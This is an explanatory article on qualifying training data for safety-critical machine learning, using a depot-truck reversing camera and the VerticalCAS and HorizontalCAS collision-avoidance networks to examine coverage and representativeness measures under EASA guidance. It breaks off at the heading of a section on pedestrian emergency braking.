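# Data qualification: how to establish that training data is fit for safety-critical machine learning

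## What it means for training data to be fit for a safety-critical use

Data qualification is the work of producing evidence that a data set is fit for a stated safety-critical use. A use is safety-critical when a failure could injure or kill someone, as it could in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, a car's emergency brake or software that reads chest X-rays. Machine learning is now used in all of these fields. Instead of writing a machine-learning component's rules by hand, engineers collect examples and use a training algorithm to fit a mathematical function, the model, to them. In conventional software assurance, engineers trace each written requirement to a piece of code and each piece of code to a test. A trained model has no such code, so much of the evidence has to come from the examples. That evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably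 safe for a stated use.

### Examples in place of written requirements

Take an invented system: a camera on the back of a delivery truck that must detect people on foot while the truck reverses in a depot yard. A conventional specification would contain a line such as "detect a person at up to 40 metres, by day and by night, in any rain". With machine learning, the engineers gather n images x₁ to xₙ, attach a label y to each ("person here" or "nobody"), and let the algorithm search for a function f that makes the average error small:

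(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Rain and darkness affect this sum only through the images that show them. If no image shows a person at night in heavy rain, no term in the sum penalises a function that misses such a person, much as if the requirement to detect them had been left out of a written specification. Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Bosch, makes the same point in the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), writing that training data "encodes the desired functionality".

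The comparison with a specification has a limit. A reviewer can often find a missing requirement by reading the specification, but a trained model returns an answer for every image, including kinds that were absent from training. The answer is often right because, for example, a person in heavy rain looks much like a person in light rain. Engineers have to show that it is right often enough.

### Stating the conditions of use

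Training data can only be shown to be fit against a stated set of conditions under which the system must work safely, called the operational design domain (ODD). For the yard camera, suppose the ODD has three parameters with three values each: light (day, dusk, night under lamps), rain (none, light, heavy) and distance to the person (0–10, 10–20 and 20–40 metres). That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and a fourth parameter with three values would make 81.

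In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define such parameters for the machine-learning component itself. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. The component's ODD can include sensor parameters, such as image brightness or blur from vibration. It can also be narrower than the whole system's ODD. If the truck has to work in fog but the detector's ODD excludes fog, something else has to protect people in those conditions.

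Some inputs that fall outside the ODD still reach the model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of assurance methods, distinguishes environmental effects from failures inside the system and from attacks. In its example, a fly on the camera lens is an environmental effect, while a cracked lens is a system failure. The survey treats gathering examples of such failures as an unsolved problem.

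Seven properties describe how well a data set serves the stated conditions.

| Property | Meaning | For the yard camera |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Measurements and labels match reality closely enough for the use | The box around each person fits the person's outline to within a few pixels |
| Relevance | The data come from conditions and equipment like those of the intended use | The images come from a camera at the height of a truck's rear door |
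| Completeness | The data contain every relevant condition, or combination of conditions, in the ODD | All 27 combinations occur |
| Balance | The classes or conditions have the relative sizes the team wants, often equal ones | Night has as many images as day |
| Representativeness | The data contain the conditions in the proportions set for the intended use | A quarter of the images show night, because a quarter of the reversing happens at night |
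| Independence | Test data share no samples, patients, scenes or other hidden links with training data | No video clip supplies images to both sets |
| Provenance | The record of where data came from, who collected it, and how it was changed | A log gives the truck, the date, the labeller and every later edit |

Completeness, representativeness and balance are easy to confuse, and they can conflict. Suppose that a quarter of the reversing happens at night, 5 percent happens in heavy rain, and 30 percent of people appear at 20–40 metres, with no link between the three. A representative set of 10,000 images then has 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 10,000, or about 38, that show a distant person at night in heavy rain. A set balanced over the 27 combinations has about 370. If completeness means only that each combination occurs, one such image is enough. A model that fails on all 38 images in the representative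 set, and on no others, still has an average accuracy of 99.6 percent, even though it fails in exactly the condition that a safety engineer would worry about.

Published definitions of "complete" data differ. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* uses the term for both suitable distributions and suitable combinations of features. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses "completeness" for combinations and "representativeness" for proportions. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes covering the whole range of relevant values from having a distribution like that of the real phenomenon. Two suppliers can therefore both report "complete" data and mean different things. A data requirement removes this ambiguity. It is a checkable statement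 of what a data set must contain or how accurate it must be, such as "at least 300 training images for each of the 27 combinations".

To judge whether labels are accurate, the team also needs a rule for which label is correct. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. Without a rule, two careful labellers may disagree.

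### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their examples into three sets. The training set supplies the terms of the sum above. The validation set helps them to choose between candidate models and settings during development. The test set measures the finished model. (Safety standards also use "validation" for the check that a requirement is the right one, which has nothing to do with this set.)

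The training, validation and test sets each support a different claim, and each needs evidence for its own claim. The developer has to show that the training examples are sufficient to teach the function, and may well add extra examples of rain and darkness to make them so. The validation set has to resemble the intended use, or the wrong model will score best on it. It also becomes less reliable with reuse, because after fifty rounds of choosing whichever model scores best on the same images, the winning score is partly luck. Test data need the strongest evidence, because an error in them makes the measurement of performance wrong. If the labellers overlooked a distant person in a test image, a detector that also misses that person is scored as correct.

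The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* calls for evidence that a model performs not much worse on test data than on training data. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples well but new ones badly. The comparison has little value unless the test data is independent of the training data. If a developer randomly splits the frames of the yard camera's video, one frame can go into the training set and the next, taken a thirtieth of a second later, into the test set, with the same person beside the same puddle. EASA asks that the test set share no data points with the training and validation sets in safety-related applications, though it would accept some overlap in less critical ones. Strictly speaking, neighbouring frames are different data points, so a random split can meet this rule. Splitting by clip, day or depot comes closer to the rule's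 purpose.

Hiding the final verification data from developers also helps. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for this because developers could otherwise tune a model to pass those particular samples without fixing the wider weakness they reveal.

### Quality as fitness for use

The properties in the table have no pass mark that suits every use. A labelling error of ten pixels may not matter for a person at 5 metres, but it may put the label for a person at 40 metres outside the truck's path. The idea that data quality depends on the use is older than modern machine learning. *Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) defines data quality as data that are "fit for use by data consumers" and reports what such consumers said they looked for. In a first survey, 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience listed 179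 attributes. In a second, 355 business-school graduates rated the importance of 118 of them and put accuracy at the top. Wang and Strong had grouped completeness under accuracy, but when they asked 18 people to sort the resulting dimensions, only four did the same, and twelve put completeness with relevance to the task.

This study concerned business databases, and its list needs changes for safety-critical use. Wang and Strong dropped traceability after the sorting exercise because participants neither grouped it consistently nor ranked it highly. Safety engineers need it. EASA wants an unambiguous trail from each data set back to its sources, with every operation along the way reproducible. Wang and Strong's definition has lasted better than their list. The ISO/IEC 5259 series of standards also ties data quality to an organisation's requirements "for a specific context" (quoted in Reis,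 Henle and colleagues, 2026, *From Big Data to Fast Data*). *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is more specific, and judges fitness against a particular claim rather than a use. Drawing on interviews with 16 practitioners, most of them in automotive and other safety-critical work, it argues that a data set can be fit for training a model but unfit for validating it.

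A data set therefore qualifies only for a specific use. Evidence that 10,000 images suit a truck's rear camera in a lit yard does not show that they suit a forklift's lower camera or an unlit yard. The evidence also goes out of date. If the depot's staff start riding electric scooters, the old images no longer represent everyone the detector will encounter. Reis and colleagues point out that ISO 8800, a safety standard for AI in road vehicles, lists ageing and reuse, along with bias, as the main limits on data's suitability.

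### From a defect in the data to harm

A defect in a data set causes harm only through a series of steps. In the yard, the defect is that the images contain no distant people at night in heavy rain. Training therefore did not constrain the learned function in those conditions, and it classifies a dim, streaked figure as background. On a wet night, the model wrongly outputs "nobody". The truck keeps reversing towards a person, which is the system hazard, and harm follows if neither the driver nor the person reacts in time.

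Five kinds of defect can start this chain:

- Gaps are conditions that the system will meet in use and that the data lack.
- Wrong labels, or label errors, are annotations that are wrong, misplaced or missing.
- A misleading correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but has no reliable link to it in use, such as a yellow vest on every person in the yard images.
- Data of unknown origin come without adequate provenance, so nobody can tell what the labels mean or whom the samples describe.
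- Tampering, or data poisoning, means that someone deliberately places samples in training data to change what a model learns.

More data of the same kind does not always fill a gap. One practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe car crashes destroy the hardware that should record them. A team can therefore have records of 10,000 crashes and still lack the tenth of crashes that, by his estimate, accounts for 95 percent of fatal accidents.

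For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), an early field study of the whole chain, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries, who worked on problems such as cancer diagnosis, landslides and road safety. They used the term "data cascades" for compounding events in which a data problem causes damage further downstream. Of the practitioners, 92 percent had met at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had met two or more in a given project. The most common trigger (54.7 percent) was using models trained on clean data in a messy physical world. Models for eye disease, for instance, failed on images with small specks of dust. The next most common triggers were too little knowledge of the field of application (43.4 percent), conflicting incentives between the people involved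 (32.1 percent) and poor documentation across organisations (20.8 percent). Some cascades took two to three years to surface. Practitioners had no direct measure of data quality, so they used the accuracy of the whole system instead.

These are self-reports from a sample that the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so the 92 percent is not a failure rate for AI projects. Inexperience and thin budgets don't fully explain the problem either. Gopinath and colleagues found defects passing in the same way through mature development organisations, where separate teams owned the data sources, models and checks, and each stage looked correct to its owner.

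A later safeguard can keep a model's error from causing harm. In her University of York article, Gauerhof mentions a tracking component that checks whether a detector's output is plausible, and a fusion component that combines several sources and reduces position errors. The system can also withhold images from a camera that has failed its self-test, or raise an alarm when an input lies outside the ODD. A safeguard helps less if it fails when the model does. A tracker that works only from the detector's output can bridge one missed frame, but it has nothing to track if the detector misses the person in every frame. An ultrasonic sensor on the bumper would still register an obstacle, though only at short range. Safeguards can also change the data requirements. If that sensor reliably stops the truck, the team can argue for a looser requirement on near distances and concentrate on far ones.

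### What engineers can check before and after training

Some checks need only the data, so engineers can run them before anyone trains a model. They can count the images in each of the 27 combinations, compare the proportions with the intended ones, search for clips that occur in both the training and the test set, have a second person relabel a sample, and trace the provenance record back to the truck. These checks work for the parameters that somebody thought to record, but EASA warns that for images, parameters such as time of day or brightness may be "too shallow", since nobody can codify every possible background.

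Other checks need a trained model because they concern how the data affects the model's behaviour. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* notes that detecting an imbalanced feature is straightforward, but understanding how the imbalance affects the model is an open problem. Finding a hidden subgroup also takes a trained model, since this is a set of cases, not marked in the labels, on which a model does much worse than its average. People who crouch to check a tyre might form one in the yard. If the labels don't record posture, counting examples won't reveal this subgroup, but reviewing the detector's misses might.

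A model can also help find label errors. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that his team runs a trained model over all its driving data and sends sequences with an unusually high loss back for relabelling. This checks far more data than human reviewers could, but it is circular because the model learned from labels of the same kind. If the labellers consistently overlooked people behind a fence, a model that also fails to detect them will have a low loss on those sequences, so they won't be sent back for relabelling.

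Data therefore cannot be fully qualified before training starts. In EASA's scheme, data verification can finish only after engineers have verified the final model on the hardware that will run it, and the final step of data verification includes reassessing the ODD.

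## Aircraft collision avoidance: measuring whether data cover the operating conditions

Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one is about to come too close. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System II is widely used today, and engineers are developing the ACAS X family of systems to succeed it. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are research versions of ACAS X in which neural networks choose the advice. VerticalCAS advises on climbing and descending, and HorizontalCAS advises on turning.

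Data for these networks are easier to qualify than images from a yard camera. VerticalCAS takes five inputs: the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time until their closest approach, and the system's previous advisory. The first four are numbers with known ranges, and the fifth is one of nine possible advisories. Engineers can therefore specify the network's whole ODD and measure how much of it a data set covers.

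Researchers at the German Aerospace Center did this in two studies. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measured completeness for VerticalCAS, and a companion study by Stefani and colleagues measured representativeness for both systems. The studies used 1.97 million rows of VerticalCAS data from the team's earlier simulations. Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and at about 30 seconds the simulator automatically carried out the network's advice. Because the rows record the behavior of finished networks, they are candidates for test data rather than training data. The team had not designed the simulations to cover the ODD, and used them to show how the measurements work.

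### What EASA asks for

Both studies try to meet objectives in EASA's concept paper. Three objectives matter here, along with DM-07-2, which is a suggested way of meeting an objective.

| Item | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State the requirements for all training, validation and test data, including their completeness, representativeness and independence |
| DM-07-2 | Check that the samples follow the right distribution over the input space and are independent of each other |
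| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate, and that the test data cover the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete, including its performance over all pairs of ODD parameters |

EASA sets no thresholds for completeness or representativeness. The criterion in DM-08 is the "necessary level" of each, and the developer has to argue what level is necessary. The completeness study treats the concept paper as mandating complete coverage, but the paper's wording is less strict, and it is still guidance, not law.

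To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the input space into many-dimensional boxes, and counting the data points in each box. For representativeness, its concept paper names standard statistical tests. EASA asks developers to set the requirements for a test before choosing one, so that they don't choose a test because their data pass it. The concept paper also draws on MLEAP, a research project whose test cases included drone collision avoidance, according to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*. MLEAP found that assessing completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, a great deal of expert judgement.

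### From 55 million combinations to 76,416

Stefani and colleagues turned box counting into a procedure. Engineers first merge parameters that describe the same condition, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, because each parameter multiplies the number of boxes. They have to check that merging doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety. The team skipped this step for VerticalCAS because it has so few inputs.

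Engineers next analyze how the parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics. For example, two aircraft 1,500 feet apart in altitude cannot close that gap in five seconds. Engineers can express these dependencies as exact constraints and exclude the impossible combinations. Other dependencies are statistical, such as the one between rain and poor light, and engineers would have to estimate them from data. A statistical dependency only makes a combination unlikely, so engineers cannot exclude it on that basis if the goal is to cover every possible combination. The study would allow them to drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees.

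Then the engineers divide each range into bins, with narrower bins where a small change affects safety more. But for the demonstration, the team used bins of equal width within each parameter. The altitude bins are 30 feet high, a little less than the height of an Airbus A320.

| Input | Range | Bins | Bins in the final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
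| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The five inputs give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. The team then reduced two inputs to a single bin each, which leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000. This step removes 99.7 percent of the combinations but is less well justified than the physical constraints. The intruder's vertical rate has one bin because every simulated intruder flew level. The previous advice has one bin because it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. However, the network uses it to keep its advice from switching back and forth, so the right output for the same geometry can depend on it. Any coverage figure from the remaining 192,000 combinations applies only to level intruders, and a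 manufacturer seeking approval could hardly leave out climbing ones.

Two constraints cut the 192,000 further. One uses the time left. The study counts an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other in altitude at the closest approach. The own aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute at most, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, an intruder can therefore only become dangerous if its relative altitude is at most

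h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet.

At 10 seconds this limit is about 633 feet, so an intruder 1,000 feet above can be ignored. Above about 26 seconds the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and excludes no states. The other constraint excludes every state in which the own aircraft is moving away from the intruder's altitude, such as descending while the intruder is above.

The study reports that 76,416 combinations remain, a reduction of 60.2 percent. Applying both constraints at the centre of each bin gives the same number. Of the 6,000 combinations of altitude and time, 4,776 lie within the altitude limit, and half of the 32 vertical rates bring the aircraft closer together in each, which leaves 4,776 × 16 = 76,416. The altitude limit alone removes about a fifth of the combinations, so most of the reduction comes from dropping the states in which the aircraft are moving apart.

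That second rule removes too much. If the intruder is 30 feet above, the own aircraft is descending at 100 feet per minute, and 10 seconds remain until the closest approach, the gap grows by about 17 feet to 47 feet, which is still a near mid-air collision by the study's definition. On the same bin centres, about 470 of the removed combinations end within 100 feet if the own aircraft holds its vertical rate. They make up only 0.4 percent of what the constraints removed, but they include some of the most dangerous states in the ODD, and the study's statement that it kept every safety-relevant combination is wrong for them. Removing a diverging state only if the predicted gap at the closest approach is more than 100 feet would fix this.

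### What the simulated encounters left empty

A combination counts as covered if at least one row of data falls in it. The coverage ratio is the number of covered combinations divided by the number required, and the study requires a ratio of 1.

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations required | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations covered | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

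The 1.97 million rows cover 2,001 of the required combinations and leave 74,415 empty. A row count alone doesn't measure coverage, because successive rows from one encounter describe nearly the same state and many fall in the same bins.

Coverage fell when the constraints were applied because they removed 4,454 of the 6,455 covered combinations. A likely reason is that the collision avoidance worked, and the simulator kept recording after it had carried out the advice and the aircraft were moving apart. Few rows show two aircraft at nearly the same altitude, still converging, with seconds to go, because the network had steered them out of that situation. Data from a system in operation will tend to have this gap wherever the system works well. To fill it, engineers have to start simulations in the dangerous states or switch off the automatic avoidance.

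In the simulations, the own aircraft's vertical rate mostly settled at one of a few values, one for each kind of advice (climb, strong climb, descend and so on), with little data in between. The companion study, which used somewhat different ranges, found data in only 64.35 percent of the bins for this parameter.

The team's script lists every missing combination. Engineers can use each one as the starting values of a new simulated encounter, run it and count again, though the team didn't do this. The work looks manageable for VerticalCAS, since about 1,240 new encounters would be enough if each filled one missing combination per second for a minute. With more parameters, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Restoring the 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate would multiply the unconstrained count by 32.

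The ratio also depends on the size of the bins. Halving the width of all three sets of bins would produce eight times as many combinations, and the same data would cover a smaller share of them. Any data set would reach 100 percent if the bins were wide enough. The bin widths therefore need their own justification in the safety case. The study took them from expert knowledge.

One way to measure coverage without bins is to compare the volume of the ODD with that of the samples' convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The hull counts empty regions between samples as covered, so adding a sample in one of them doesn't increase the measured coverage. Bins are more practical because engineers can use the empty ones to choose which encounter to simulate next.

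### Every combination or every pair

EASA's LM-16 mentions pairs of parameters, and covering pairs is a much weaker requirement than the one in the completeness study. Pairwise coverage means that for any two parameters, every combination of their bins occurs somewhere in the data, whatever values the other parameters have. The five inputs of VerticalCAS have 19,280 such pairs of bins, compared with 55,296,000 full combinations, and a single test state covers ten pairs, one for each pair of parameters. Altitude and time have the most pairs of bins, 6,000, so a pairwise test set needs at least 6,000 states.

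Covering every pair of conditions is not enough in collision avoidance, because the danger comes from three conditions at once: a small difference in altitude, little time, and a vertical rate that closes the gap. Three encounters can cover every pair of these conditions without including the combination of all three that the system exists to handle. In the first, the difference in altitude is small and little time is left, but the aircraft are moving apart vertically. In the second, the difference is small and the aircraft are converging, but 50 seconds remain. In the third, the aircraft are converging with little time left, but they are 1,400 feet apart vertically.

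The two demands also differ in subject, since LM-16 is about evaluating the model's performance and DM-08 is about the test data covering the ODD. A developer could reasonably require pairwise coverage for parameters that hardly interact, and coverage of every combination of the few parameters that determine whether two aircraft collide.

### Three ways to compare data with a target

Completeness does not account for proportions, because a bin with one row counts as much as a bin with a million. To measure representativeness, engineers first set a target distribution for each parameter, which gives the share of the data that each bin should hold. Stefani and colleagues recommend basing the target on real operations if possible. Their next choices are, in order, a trustworthy simulation, a physical argument, and expert opinion or an existing standard. If none of these is available, the parameter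 stays open for further investigation. In their own demonstration, they used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions throughout.

Let Pᵢ be the target share of bin i, Qᵢ the observed share, and n the number of rows. The study considers three measures of the mismatch.

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each relative to its target share, and multiplies the sum by n:

χ² = n × [(Q₁ − P₁)²/P₁ + … + (Qₖ − Pₖ)²/Pₖ]

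The chi-squared test gives the probability of a value at least this large if the rows were random draws from the target. If that probability, the p-value, is below 0.05, the usual practice is to reject the data as a sample from the target.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares as ratios:

D = P₁ × ln(P₁/Q₁) + … + Pₖ × ln(Pₖ/Qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and it grows fastest when bins that should contain data have almost none. If such a bin were empty, the divergence would be infinite, so the study replaces each observed share of zero with one in a million. The replacement value strongly affects the result, since an empty bin with a target share of 0.25 adds 3.1 to the divergence at one in a million but only 1.4 at one in a thousand.

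Cramér's V removes the sample size from chi-squared:

V = √(χ²/n)

If four bins each have a target share of 0.25, but one holds 0.7 of the data and the others hold 0.1 each, the squared differences are 0.2025 once and 0.0225 three times. Their sum is 0.27, and dividing by 0.25 gives χ²/n = 1.08, so V is about 1.04. The divergence D is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.7) + 3 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1), or about −0.26 + 0.69 = 0.43. V and D are the same whether the shares come from a hundred rows or a million.

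For a fixed mismatch, chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of rows, so it is useless as a pass mark for large data sets. Suppose four bins each have a target share of 0.25, and the observed shares are 0.251, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.249, a mismatch that no engineer would care about. Then χ²/n is 0.000008. With 10,000 rows, χ² is 0.08, far below the limit of about 7.8 for four bins. With 1.97 million rows, it is 15.8, and the test rejects the data. No real process matches its target exactly, so a large enough sample always leads to rejection.

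Stefani and colleagues had this problem with the time to closest approach in VerticalCAS. Its distribution is almost perfectly flat, as the target requires, yet the p-value was many orders of magnitude below 0.05 for every number of bins they tried. They dropped the test and kept the divergence and V. They documented their reason, which is sound, but a developer with a worse reason could do the same, which is why EASA advises fixing the requirements beforehand.

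Besides sample size, another problem with the test is that it assumes the rows are independent draws, and rows from the same encounter are not. The effective number of observations is therefore closer to the number of encounters than to 1.97 million. Neither V nor the divergence corrects for this, because both use the shares of rows unadjusted, even if a few long encounters supply most of the rows in a bin.

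To turn the two measures into verdicts, the study proposes these bands:

| Rating | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 and above | 0.40 and above |

A parameter passes if each of its bins holds at least one row and both measures meet that parameter's tolerance, for instance "good" or better.

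### Altitude: nearly the whole range, in the wrong proportions

The VerticalCAS data for relative altitude span 92.96 percent of the range and fill 89.65 percent of the bins. (The study lists 100 bins for this parameter, which could only give a whole percentage, so it must have counted the filled bins on a different grid.) The data look nearly complete by these two figures, but the divergence is 1.04, twice the value at which the study rates a parameter as failed.

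The target was a broad normal distribution over the range from −2,800 to 2,800 feet. Most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero. Most of the divergence comes from the regions between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet on either side of zero, where the data contain far fewer encounters than the target distribution. A test set with these proportions would measure the network's performance almost entirely on encounters at similar altitudes.

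For the same data, the study reports a Cramér's V of 0.168, which counts as "good". It attributes the disagreement to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins, but under its own formula a V of 0.168 and a divergence of 1.04 cannot both be right. This V implies that χ²/n is 0.028. Each empty bin adds at least its own target share to χ²/n, so the empty bins together can hold at most 2.8 percent of the target. Even if a single empty bin held all of that, the divergence would be at most about 0.26.

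The study's discussion suggests the cause. It describes V as normalised by both the sample size and the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), but the formula in the methods section doesn't divide by the degrees of freedom. If the software did divide by them, 99 for altitude, then multiplying the printed value by √99 recovers the V defined by the formula. The altitude figure becomes 1.67, a clear fail. The table applies the same correction to every parameter (√19 for the intruder's speed, which has 20 bins).

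| Parameter | D | V as printed | V after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| VerticalCAS: own vertical rate | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
| VerticalCAS: time to closest approach | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) | 0.013 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: distance to intruder | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
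| HorizontalCAS: bearing | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |
| HorizontalCAS: intruder speed | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) | 0.09 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: time to closest approach | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) | 0.06 (excellent) |

Other numbers in the study support the correction. For small mismatches, D is approximately V²/2. The corrected V gives 0.022 for distance, where the printed divergence is 0.024, and 0.0018 for time in HorizontalCAS, where it is 0.0019. The printed values of V would make both results about a hundred times too small. The chi-squared test also supports the correction. With a V of 0.0013 for time in VerticalCAS, χ² would be about 3 for 1.97 million rows. The limit for 100 bins is about 123, so the test could not have rejected the data, as the study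 reports it did. The correction does not explain the result for the intruder's speed. The corrected V there implies a divergence of about 0.004, a tenth of the printed one, so something else must differ in that row.

After the correction, altitude, own vertical rate and bearing fail on both measures, and most of the apparent disagreement between the measures disappears. Distance drops from "excellent" to "moderate" on V and would no longer pass a rule requiring "good" on both. Three of the four parameters that fail describe where the other aircraft is and which way it is heading, and the fourth is the own aircraft's vertical rate. All four fail the study's own rule even without the correction, because none has data in every bin.

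### The earlier test on bearing wear

The German team took the chi-squared test from a project with the opposite problem, too little data. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises this work, which the agency published with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023. The project's model estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, or how long they will last before they need replacing, for maintenance on the ground. Such a model typically takes a series of readings from several sensors over a window of time, as *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) explains.

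To check representativeness, the project compared the time the aircraft spent in each phase of flight with the normal distributions that its ODD prescribed. It used chi-squared as the main example, along with three other tests of fit. According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA reported that the tests could reject data that looked as if they matched the target, and that a different significance level could change the result but would need to be justified. Small or empty bins also made the result less reliable. With only a few hundred flights, the chi-squared result may depend on a handful of them, while with two million simulated rows the test rejects the data whatever they look like. V and the divergence avoid the large-sample problem but not the small-sample one, because the shares in a small sample are uncertain and the study gives no margin of error for either measure.

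ForMuLA also checked completeness by setting mission types against operating environments in a grid and visually inspecting how the data spread over it. The two German studies replace this inspection with a number and a list of gaps, which another engineer can recompute. The errors above were found because the team had published its bin counts, constraints and formulas.

### How far the measurements reach

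Each rating depends on the target, and the targets in the representativeness study are assumptions. According to the study, the failures for altitude and vertical rate partly reflect the choice of broad normal distributions as targets, since real encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude. Records of real traffic might show that the simulated altitudes were roughly right and the target was wrong. Good ratings can also be uninformative. Recording encounters at a fixed rate during a countdown produces a flat distribution of the time left, so even a file with one encounter copied a thousand times would be rated "excellent" for time. That rating is therefore little evidence of which encounters the data contain.

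The ranges are also assumptions. For VerticalCAS, the completeness study uses relative altitudes up to 1,500 feet and times up to 60 seconds, while the companion study uses 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Both studies say the values were chosen to demonstrate a method. For a real approval, the results would have to refer to a single ODD so that they could be combined into one argument.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. The method places a smooth bump on each recorded state, with a height of 1 at that state and falling towards 0 with distance. At any new state, it combines the values of the bumps, so that 0.6 and 0.5, for example, give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state belongs to the ODD if the combined value exceeds a threshold, which is set with the help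 of held-back data. If a state known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method shrinks the bumps around it. The resulting ODD can have any shape, so it captures links between parameters that a list of separate ranges misses.

If engineers define the ODD from the data, the data will cover it almost by definition, and a dangerous condition that nobody recorded will fall outside the ODD instead of being identified as a gap. That is acceptable only if the aircraft can recognise such a condition in flight and hand control to a fallback. To check whether the data are complete, engineers need an ODD based on another source, such as records of real traffic that were not used to build the data set.

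The representativeness study also checks each parameter separately, so it can miss a mismatch in their combinations. Suppose that half of all encounters should be at similar altitudes and, independently, half should be converging rather than diverging. If all the encounters at similar altitudes in the data are diverging and all the rest are converging, each parameter matches its target, and D and V are both zero. Yet the data contain no encounters that are both at similar altitudes and converging, which should make up a quarter of the total. The completeness count would detect this gap, but a single row with that combination would be enough to close it.

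The team therefore wants developers to pass both checks, starting with representativeness, because adding data to fix the proportions changes which combinations occur. Adding encounters to fill empty combinations also shifts the proportions. Developers can avoid repeatedly alternating between the two fixes by keeping two test sets, a representative one for estimating average performance and one spread over all the combinations for finding weak spots.

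The rating bands are rules of thumb, as the team says, and they don't agree with each other. Since D is about V²/2 for small mismatches, a divergence just under 0.05, rated "excellent", corresponds to a V of about 0.32, rated "poor". The printed values of V were too small to reveal this disagreement. The bands for V come from conventions that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed for the behavioural sciences, and nothing connects them to the risk of a collision. The team says that any formal certification argument would first need tolerances based on each parameter's importance for safety.

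Finally, a filled bin shows that a test took place there, but not whether the network gave the right advice. Stefani and colleagues make this point using Jeffrey Voas's older model of software testing. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a bin meets only the first of these conditions.

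Even when the engineers check the advice for every row, one row per bin is weak evidence. If the network gives wrong advice in a tenth of a bin, a single random state from that bin has a 10 percent chance of revealing it. The engineers need 29 states to raise that chance to 95 percent, or about 2.2 million states for all 76,416 combinations. The team already had nearly that many rows, but they reach only 2,001 of the required combinations, and the 2.2 million would have to be spread evenly over all of them. Bins can also mislead because they divide the inputs, while the network's internal representation may place two neighbouring states far apart. Experiments are needed to test whether higher coverage goes with fewer failures.

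For networks as small as these, mathematical proof may work better than sampling. Formal verification tools try to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input within given ranges, so one proof could cover a whole bin. ForMuLA's main purpose was to show that such tools could provide evidence for EASA's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. Collins Aerospace also contributed a network that estimates remaining useful life to the annual competition for these tools, where it was one of the benchmarks in 2026.

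## Emergency braking for pedestrians: deriving data requirements from a safety requirement

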